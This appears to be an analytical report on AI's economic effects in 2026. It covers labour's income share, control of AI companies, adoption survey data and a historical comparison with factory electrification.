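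Meta's recent history shows both the extent and the limits of this power. At a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up a plan called Project OT ("organization transformation"). *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) reports, from internal documents and interviews, that they considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and giving much of the daily work to agents. The company also installed software on American employees' computers to record clicks and keystrokes so that AI systems could learn to do their tasks, according to Veja's *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou*.

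Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May, but the night before, Zuckerberg cancelled planning for a second round in November. Employees were in open revolt by then, and the share who viewed the company favourably had fallen from 74% to 55%. The AI agents were also disappointing. Veja reports that AI-assisted changes to internal code rose 220% in a year, while new or improved features reaching users rose only 36%, and technical and security incidents rose 40%. Meta maintains that its plans were only scenarios and that it never assumed it would carry out all of them. It later suspended the monitoring and let some reassigned staff return to their old jobs.

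Little of this power comes from AI. Mill owners chose the looms, and employers have long decided which software their staff must use. But AI could make leaders less dependent on their staff's cooperation. The revolt at Meta probably had some force because the company still needed the employees who revolted, and it would have had less if the agents had worked as planned. Ottino and Uzzi worry that leaders could also lose useful objections. When a chief executive's question passes through several people, one of them may remember that the company tried the idea three years ago. An agent that answers directly saves time, but the chief executive may not hear about the earlier attempt.

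### Who gains, and how much of it is due to AI

Labour's share of US gross domestic income, the part employees receive as pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits from domestic business reached a record 13.2% of income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

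Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Another official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least two thirds of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed. Economists attribute the long decline to several causes, including older automation, imports from countries with cheaper labour, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees. Some of it is an accounting effect, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive their pay as business profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't count as labour income.

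The latest drop is harder to dismiss. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) put labour's share of gross domestic income at 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, down from 58% in 1980. A year later the share was 49.6%. That 1.8-point drop was about twelve times the average yearly fall over the previous 45 years, and in an economy of about $33 trillion it equals roughly $600 billion a year. Single years are noisy and statisticians revise the figures, so projecting this pace forward would be a mistake, but the drop did coincide with the AI boom.

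AI could reduce labour's share by doing work that firms used to pay people for. There isn't much sign of this yet in economy-wide data. More than 90% of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect of AI on employment at their firms over three years. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026) that the productivity gains behind the record profits largely predate AI. Loukas Karabarbounis of the University of Minnesota thinks AI could already be helping to lower labour's share in a way that doesn't show up in job counts, because it can do some of the tasks of highly paid people. A computer science graduate, for example, might still find a job, but at a lower salary.

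AI could also reduce labour's share of income by raising the profits of the companies that sell it and the equipment it runs on, and the evidence for this is better. Technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, and they employ few people for their size. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, made about six times as much profit as the retailer Walmart with less than a tenth of the employees.

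Taiwan, which makes much of the world's AI hardware, is the clearest example. Employees there received a record low 41.27% of national output in 2025, down from 43.03% a year earlier, according to UDN's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*. Tsai Yu-tai, an official at the national statistics agency, attributes the shift to rapid growth in electronics, which needs expensive machines and relatively few workers. The employee share can fall this way even if AI replaces no workers in Taiwan. Tsai adds that some of the profits return to households as dividends, so the employee share doesn't capture all household income.

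There is less evidence about the companies that merely use AI. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each company had built AI into its business, based on annual reports filed with the US securities regulator. Profit margins followed a J-curve, dipping at intermediate levels of adoption, then rising among the companies that used AI most deeply. Revenue per employee did not differ significantly across adoption levels. Technology companies made up about two thirds of the advanced adopters, so the pattern may reflect very profitable companies adopting AI early more than AI making companies profitable. Yu and colleagues claim no causal link.

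Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes three scenarios that Anthropic published in 2026. In the most extreme, labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 while economic growth reaches 15% a year. The economy would have to grow by a third to keep total wages level, which takes about two years at that rate, and after that total wages would rise. But nearly one in five knowledge workers would have no job in this scenario, so outcomes would differ greatly from person to person.

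### Control of the companies that build AI

A company's owners don't always control it, and Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 is an unusually clear example. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven directs that vote, so four people can decide it. Another share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can't itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace most of the board.

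Neither special share entitles its holder to any money. The founders' wealth comes from their ordinary shares. Each founder holds about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after the company's stock market debut in November, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth around $20 billion. Each stake also carries 1.6% of the total votes. Together, the founders therefore have about 61% of the votes with about 22% of the ordinary shares.

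All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so without losing the special vote, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If they keep the pledge, they will therefore give up most of their financial gain but keep control. Supporters can reasonably argue that this arrangement lets the company turn down profitable but dangerous projects, which Anthropic warns investors it may do. It also prevents outside shareholders from correcting the founders' bad judgments. Founders of older technology companies kept special voting shares too, so the arrangement isn't a product of AI. Elon Musk has more personal control of SpaceX, which has an AI division, than any one founder has of Anthropic.

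The small number of companies building the most capable models has more to do with AI itself. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and few organisations could do the same. The United States and China together control close to 90% of the world's AI computing power, investment and notable models, according to Financial Times figures cited by Financial Express. But a handful of producers can still compete hard enough to pass most of the benefit to customers, as in aviation, where two companies make most of the world's large airliners and flying is still cheap.

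### When money can't buy the best model

Developers can also concentrate AI by limiting who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with markedly stronger hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Even a rich person outside that group couldn't buy access. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

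On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The public had waited about two months for access to such a model, and its safeguards restricted certain uses by sending some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction had a public purpose. If a bank repairs a flaw before criminals find it, its customers benefit without using the model themselves. But a private company chose who would go first, and the chosen organisations may also have learned things unrelated to security. A two-month delay probably matters little for most work, but it would matter more if progress sped up or the delays lengthened. If the length of task that agents can complete doubled every four months, organisations with a two-month lead would have agents that could complete tasks 1.4 times as long, and a one-year lead would make that eight times as long. The companies that build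 the models have this kind of lead whenever they use a model internally before releasing it.

### Evidence that the benefits spread

More than a billion people use AI, many of them without paying, and labour's share of income doesn't measure most of what they gain. A tenant who gets free help with a letter to her landlord is better off, but her wages and her landlord's profits may not change. Zuckerberg expects this kind of access to extend to agents. *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his July 2026 prediction that billions of people would have one within five years. He sells such agents, and *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the same month that Meta's work on them was going more slowly than he had hoped.

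Open-weight models are a stronger reason to expect the benefits to spread, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. The best ones, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models. As long as that gap stays short, no company can charge much for abilities that were new a year ago. But running a model takes computing power, so a small firm can download the same model as a large firm but cannot run as many copies of it.

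Early experiments suggested that AI helps less skilled workers most. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies. With it, workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled solved roughly 30% more, while the most experienced gained very little. The system had learned from past conversations, so newcomers could pick up the best workers' habits from its suggestions. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang likewise found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

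The result was different in an experiment in Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well gained, while those who were struggling did worse. A likely reason is that a support worker can send a good suggested reply unchanged, whereas a business owner has to judge which advice to follow. If so, AI narrows differences in skill when people can use its answers directly, but may widen them when people have to choose which answers to use.

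Better performance doesn't guarantee better pay, either. If newcomers can do the work of veterans, an employer may stop paying extra for experience. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers that found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings up to 2024. They also cite American payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Less skilled workers may therefore find it harder to get a job, even if AI helps them the most once they have one.

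### One firm with a million agents

In a hypothetical country of 20 million workers, everybody has an excellent free chatbot, but one firm also has a million capable agents. Because the agents work quickly and never sleep, each does as much as ten people, and together they do half of the country's work. A survey of AI use would show perfect equality, since cleaners and chief executives would ask the same chatbot similar questions. It would not show that the economy had changed enormously, or that one board of directors controlled that change.

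Suppose customers used to pay $50,000 a year for each of ten million workers, and one firm's agents can do each worker's job for $5,000. With no competitor, the firm can charge $45,000, which earns it $400 billion a year in profit and saves its customers $50 billion. If a second firm builds equally good agents and competition pushes the price close to cost, the profit almost disappears and customers save about $450 billion. In both cases, the agents do the same work and ten million people have to find something else to do. Whether those people share in the gain depends on what the remaining work pays and on what the state does for them.

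Competition would therefore spread the gain widely, but only two company boards would control the agents. Taxes or public ownership of shares could also spread the money, but every household might receive a generous payment from the agents' work and still have no say in what the agents did.

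## How widely and how deeply AI is used in 2026

Surveys of AI use in the United States have the same weakness as the survey in the imaginary country. They are much better at measuring how many people use AI than how much of the work it does. Since late 2025, researchers have found that a tenth of American firms use AI, that nearly half of American workers do, and that about 2% of households pay for it. All three figures are probably right, though they seem to contradict one another.

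*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard, provides the most detailed evidence. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the answers by firm size. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers company payments for AI, using the records of Ramp, a corporate-card company where Kharazian is lead economist. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) covers the general public, and Xataka's *Mientras China acelera a toda velocidad, EEUU vive otra realidad* gives PNC Bank's figures for households that pay for AI.

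| Source | Question or test | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Workers among about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 | May 2026 | 45% |
| Census Bureau, charted by Willison | Did the business use AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks? | 200,000 businesses per round | To October 2026 | 21% of firms with 5 to 9 staff, 41% of those with 250 or more |
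| Kharazian | Any payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's business customers | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Pew Research Center | Do you "ever use AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot"? | 5,119 adults | February 2026 | 49% |
| PNC Bank, in Xataka | Payment for a generative AI subscription | PNC's own customers | May 2026 | 2.2% of households |

### Why the answers differ so much

Estimates of AI use at the end of 2025 ranged from about a tenth of firms to two fifths of workers, depending on what surveys measured. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that about 10% of firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI "in producing goods or services". When the bureau began asking in November about use in any business function, the share jumped to about 18%, though the firms themselves had hardly changed. A bakery whose bookkeeper drafts letters with ChatGPT, for example, counts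 under the new question but probably didn't under the old one.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share using it from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the figure for firms with a survey of workers that November, in which about 41% said they used generative AI at work.

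Firms that report using AI employ only 32% of workers, so even if all their employees used it, some of the 41% of workers who use AI must work for employers that don't report any use. Some of these people work for the government, including most schools, which a business survey leaves out. The rest presumably use a chatbot without telling whoever fills in the form.

Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries use AI, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026 said their organisations do. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) points out that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which count as users as soon as one department uses AI. Ramp's customers are also unrepresentative. Half of them paid for AI in March 2026, while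 the government's estimate for all firms was 18.9%, as Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Newspapers that quote the Ramp figure as the share of "American businesses" therefore overstate adoption.

The census series may also soon become harder to interpret. Since 19 October 2026, the survey question has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI" for AI, because an executive order requires the government to use that name.

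### Many users, few customers

Bank and card records show that very few households pay for AI. About 3% of Bank of America's households did, spending a median of $20 (Bank of America Institute, 2026). A study of American card payments by Mark Egan and colleagues, described in Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, found that 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of four big AI companies in April 2026. Between 20 and 45% of a company's subscribers were still with it a year later. About 4% of PNC's high-income households paid for AI, compared with fewer than 1% of its poorest. Roughly a quarter of households pay for streaming (Illingworth, 2026, *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*).

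These figures give some support to Smart's premise that personal AI for ordinary people is unprofitable, although PNC's share had more than doubled in a year. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary people gain little from AI. Free versions are good enough for most purposes, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is equivalent to about 0.5% of national output, although output statistics don't include it.

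Some people don't want to use AI even when it is free. Illingworth reports that 83% of the non-users in Pew's survey gave lack of interest as a reason, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

### What workers use AI for

Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 to find out what AI does at work. They asked each person for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks from an official list of about 2,000, and asked which ones they did. People who used AI then marked the tasks it regularly helped with.

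Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. More than half use it in only about 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of tasks. The task with the highest share of AI users is reading documents to gather technical information, at 61% of the workers who do it.

People who do the same work often differ in whether they use AI. A person's occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for that task, while the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%. Some people use AI for nearly everything they can and others for nothing, and their age, education, race and sex explain very little of the difference.

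Experience may explain more. People who had already used AI for six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early users may simply be keener, so Bick and colleagues also looked at the other tasks in each person's job. Suppose two people in similar occupations both write schedules, but only one also analyses data, which many people do with AI. If learning carries over between tasks, the one who analyses data should be more likely to use AI for schedules too. Consistent with this, when use across a person's other tasks rose by 10 percentage points, use for a given task rose by 5 to 7 points.

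If this is right, use will deepen as people learn, even without better models. So far, AI use has mostly spread to more people. Users' average hours with AI at work have been flat since late 2024, though newcomers who use it lightly may be holding the average down.

The survey probably misses some use. It defines generative AI as something that produces text, images, audio or video "in response to prompts", which is a fair description of a chatbot. Respondents may not think of AI features inside other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. The survey may also leave out most of the hours that agents work unattended.

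### From users to national output

The national effect of AI can be worked out for 100 typical workers who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the averages for the second quarter of 2026, from the same survey:

1. In the past week, 39 of the 100 used generative AI for work.
2. They used it during 6.3% of everyone's working hours. That is 252 hours, or between six and seven per user.
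3. They saved time equal to 2.2% of everyone's hours. That is 88 hours, or a little over two per user.
4. If they spent all the saved time on equally useful work, the 100 workers did as much as 102.2 would have done without AI.
5. Labour accounts for about 57% of costs in Acemoglu's formula, so with the same buildings and machines, output rises by about 1.25%. In the American economy that is roughly $400 billion a year.

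The third step relies on users' guesses. The survey asks them how many extra hours they would have needed to complete the same work without AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). The New Republic reports a productivity gain of about 5%. That figure seems to describe users only, since saving two hours in a 40-hour week is a productivity gain of a little over 5%. The average saving across the whole workforce is 2.2%.

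The fourth step may overstate the gain. If people spend half of the saved time on longer breaks, output rises by only about 0.6%. But AI users tend to be in better-paid occupations, so an hour of their time is probably worth more than average. Even 0.6% is close to the 0.7% that Acemoglu expected over ten years. AI's effect may be well ahead of his estimate, workers may be overestimating how much time it saves them, or both.

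Extending today's kind of use to everyone would not transform the economy. If all 100 workers used AI as the 39 current users do, they would save 5.6% of their hours, and output would be about 3% higher than without AI. Larger gains would require AI to do whole jobs that it now only helps people with.

These savings are also growing slowly. Hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in about a year and a half, which adds roughly 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth. AI's effect on productivity in national statistics should be about that size.

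### How much is chat and how much is agents

Chatbots clearly have more users than agents. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme. Of those who used AI, 86% used stand-alone chatbots and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 15% of all the owners had fully integrated AI into their core operations. These owners are keener on AI than most small-business owners, so agents are probably rarer among other small businesses. Stanford HAI found that 88% of the organisations in its data used AI in 2025, but that their use of agents "remains early".

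Spending, however, is concentrated in a few firms. The median firm on Ramp spent $16 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than the price of a $20 chatbot subscription. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee that month. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Employees can't spend $10,200 a month each by typing questions, so most of the money must go to software that calls models automatically. This software includes agents used inside the firm and AI products that the firm sells to its customers.

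Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and Kharazian attributes their lead to coding agents. Anthropic's revenue also suggests heavy automated use. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), about 80% of it in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from metered use, which customers pay for by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Metered use also includes chat features that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Even so, agents may already account for most of what businesses spend on AI, although most people who use AI have never used an agent.

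AI companies' usage reports don't settle how widely or deeply AI is used, because the best-known ones analyse conversations. Bick and colleagues compared reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey and found little agreement between the reports and the survey, or among the reports themselves. In the companies' data, ten activities make up between 46% and 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey. The companies usually can't see a user's occupation, so they file a lawyer's contract and a scientist's paper under "editing", while the lawyer would call the work legal drafting and the scientist would call it research. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports also leave out employer-provided accounts, where much agent use probably takes place.

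### Do the agents work on Sundays?

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) looked for autonomous agents by measuring the share of tokens used on Sundays. Agents working around the clock would use as many tokens on a Sunday as on any other day, which would push Sunday's share toward one seventh, or 14.3%. Among Ramp's customers, that share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

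This is good evidence against the idea that many companies now run "software factories" nonstop. It is weaker evidence that AI remains a chat product, because agents are also used during working hours. If a programmer starts an agent on Tuesday morning and checks the result after lunch, all its tokens are used on Tuesday. Similarly, the use of customer service agents depends on when customers contact them.

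The comparison depends on how quiet Sundays would be without agents. People use company cards for hotels and restaurants at weekends, so office work may well fall further on Sundays than card payments do. If Sunday's share of human-directed use were 3%, round-the-clock agents could be using almost 30% of all tokens and Sunday's overall share would still be 6.3%. But that share fell from 9.8% in a year when such agents became much more capable, which counts against the view that they are spreading quickly.

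### Will AI stay mainly a chat product?

The evidence from 2026 makes a reasonable case that AI will spread slowly beyond chatbots. Most people who use AI ask it questions, and few value the answers enough to pay for them. Companies outside a small group in technology, finance and technical services spend very little on it. Growth in the number of paying companies has also slowed. Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, thinks that paid adoption is near the top of its S-curve, the pattern in which a product spreads slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If so, further growth would have to come from firms using AI more intensively, and so far heavy use is mostly confined to writing software. Programmers can test what an agent produces by running it, but few other workers can check its work as easily.

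Recent growth in the use of agents weakens this case. Customer-support departments' share of classified spending on Ramp rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suspects that many of these departments are running customer-service chatbots. These may look like chat to the customer, but no employee reads each reply and decides what to do with it. A system that also issues refunds is an agent by Staufer and colleagues' definition.

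Spending figures also understate growth in use when prices fall. AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65% in October, but the average price of a token fell by 21%, which implies that customers used nearly 30% more tokens than in September. Some of that increase may be waste, since agents can use many tokens on a simple job, but the market still seems to be growing.

The timing of surveys matters most for consumer use. Pew did its fieldwork in February 2026, and the latest results from Bick and colleagues are from May. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and Google widened access to Gemini's Tasks in November. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes agents that can find and cancel subscriptions their users have forgotten. The surveys show that AI was mainly a chat product for most people in the first half of 2026, but they give little indication of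 whether those people will hand over errands now that they can.

The disagreement is largely about whether software is the first field to change or a special case. If it's the first, customer support may be the second, and AI spending in insurance claims or bookkeeping should jump similarly within a few years. If it's a special case, AI spending in other departments should level off at a few chatbot subscriptions.

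### Five fields compared

The survey by Bick and colleagues shows large differences between fields, and even within them.

| Field | Share of workers who use AI on the job | What probably shapes use |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Computer programmers 81%, software developers 79% | The work is all on screen, and coding agents are good. |
| Office work | Market researchers 79%, insurance claims clerks 34%, receptionists 8% | People who analyse and write have more freedom than people who follow set procedures. |
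| Medicine | Medical secretaries 17%, practical nurses 10% | Much of the work is physical, records are confidential and errors are dangerous. |
| Education | Special education teachers 71% | Teachers have some freedom in how they plan lessons. |
| Customer service | Customer service representatives 30%, bank tellers 18% | Employers set the procedures and choose the software. |

AI's abilities alone do not explain this pattern. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up, and Bick and colleagues calculated what share of workers would use AI if use followed those scores. The calculation gives 61% for both medical secretaries and customer service representatives, far above the actual figures, and 39% for special education teachers, below the actual figure. These gaps are among the largest in the survey. Across all occupations, the scores account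 for about half of the variation in use. Bick and colleagues suggest that people who decide for themselves how to do their work find uses that nobody predicted, while rules and confidential data limit how much clerks use AI.

In medicine, use is low even for work done on a computer. About 15% of people who prepare medical documents use AI for that task, compared with only 4% of those who evaluate patients' conditions. The true figure for documents may be higher if some staff don't count software that drafts notes in the background as generative AI.

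The survey may understate AI use in customer service because it relies on representatives to report whether they use AI. A company can also install a system that answers customers without involving a representative, and the remaining staff would then report no change even if AI handled half of the calls. This may be why support departments' spending rose so fast while fewer than a third of representatives said they used AI, although the two figures also cover different firms and dates.

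Figures for single occupations are rough, because some are based on as few as 20 people. With a sample that small, the true share behind a reported 60% could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. More data would probably help check the survey's finding that 61% of construction equipment operators use AI.

### Traces in the economy

Workers' own reports imply that AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in national statistics. Direct surveys of firms are a better place to look for AI's effects.

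Few firms report that AI has affected employment. In the Census Bureau's survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok notes that 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, and that the answers were similar for small and large firms. Two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added positions, according to The Tribune.

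These answers suggest that AI has caused few layoffs, but they are less reassuring about hiring. A manager who doesn't replace a retiree may not count that as a change or connect it with AI. A few very large employers could also cut many jobs without affecting a survey that counts firms. The drop in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI is consistent with either explanation, and it would barely show in the bureau's figures.

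There is even less evidence on profits outside the technology industry. Yu and colleagues judged from annual reports that 11% of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their business by 2025 and another 10% used it in production, while 18% mentioned neither using it nor planning to. The deepest users had higher profit margins, but most were technology companies, so their margins are a poor guide to other industries. Large labour savings would also raise revenue per employee, but Yu and colleagues did not find it to be higher.

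In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

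## The argument for slow diffusion and the record of earlier technologies

Half a percentage point a year is a small gain from systems that can prove famous theorems, but it would not surprise Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to change how nearly everyone works.

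Narayanan's slides predict that most knowledge work will go through generative AI, as it now goes through the internet, and that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. This is close to the agent forecast with a later date, so the essay does not support the chatbot forecast. Someone who accepts the whole essay could expect agents to do most office work in 2060 and still expect 2036 to look fairly familiar.

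### The four premises

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it.
2. Productive use spreads at the pace at which people learn and organisations change.
3. AI is not yet dependable enough to do consequential work without supervision.
4. Many of the limits on AI lie outside it, in laws, institutions and the need to try things out in the real world, so better AI does not remove them.

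Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades.

The premise about dependability supports this conclusion but isn't essential to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI. If agents stopped making mistakes tomorrow, a hospital would still have to decide which agents may read patients' records, who is responsible for their decisions, and what clerks should do once agents take over their work.

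Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as a "very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. That description fits the chain from invention to use, which hardly anyone disputes, but not the claim that it takes "decades". The premises imply a delay, but they are as consistent with eight years as with forty, so the estimate of its length has to come from the record of earlier technologies.

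The two also decline to predict what 2035 will look like, because they think it depends too much on choices people have yet to make. They did predict, in September 2025, that the world would look pretty much the same in 2027. So far that prediction has held up well for employment and badly for mathematics and programming.

### The exception Narayanan allows in 2026

In July 2026 Narayanan restated the argument in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable.

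Ten months earlier, the guide had applied the framework even to self-improving AI, arguing that an AI cannot remove external limits by improving its own design. It conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself. By 2026, that concession was part of the main claim.

Narayanan has not conceded much, since he still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the exception makes his view easier to test, because one kind of news about models could now cast doubt on it. In 2025, he and Kapoor held that no news about models should do so.

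### What can happen before AI spreads

The first premise is close to true by definition for productivity, because a model saves time only when people use it. It is less true for who gains, because investors and manufacturers act on what they expect AI to do. In Taiwan, making AI hardware has already lowered employees' share of output, regardless of how much the buyers use it. Income can therefore shift towards owners long before AI spreads through ordinary work.

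The slow-diffusion argument also depends on assuming that a technology needs many users to have large effects. Installing electric motors in one mill did not make other mills more productive. But if one company uses AI to find a drug that passes clinical trials, patients everywhere may benefit.

Most past technologies were slow to raise productivity. An International Monetary Fund article (IMF, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830. James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769, but the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy for their gains to show. Software, where AI agents currently work best, is a similarly small part of the American economy.

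### How factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

The best-known precedent for a technology that spread slowly is the electrification of American factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why productivity was growing so slowly in the early age of computers. He argued that the computer was following a path similar to that of the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current.

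In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows alongside them. As Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains, the shafts turned all day however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or even the whole factory. Electricity changed this arrangement in stages:

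- From the 1880s, some factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
- Factories then began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Engineers called this group drive.
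- Finally, under unit drive, each machine got its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Factories probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883, but the big productivity gains began some 36 years later. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

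High electricity prices, which fell substantially only after about 1914, caused part of the delay. But David and Wright attribute much of it to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building from the 1890s could save some fuel by putting a motor in the basement. To get the rest of the benefit, he would have had to knock the building down, which was rarely profitable. Many firms waited until the 1920s, when investment conditions were good and they were building new plants anyway.

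Like the Taftville mill, a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot about an odd invoice has better technology, but the work around her has not changed. This fits the evidence of 2026 well, since many people use AI but its effect on output is small. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) offers the light bulb as another model. It raised productivity growth while it was spreading, but that effect faded once everyone had one. If people only ever add chatbots to existing jobs, AI will probably follow the same pattern.

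A forty-year delay is not inevitable, though. Real hourly wages in American industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had stopped. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the boom to the combination of electricity and this change in the labour market. If wages had jumped in 1905, the new factories might have come sooner.

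The boom was also smaller outside manufacturing. Total factor productivity rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year. Similar growth from AI would make for an excellent decade but would still fall short of most economists' thresholds for transformative AI.

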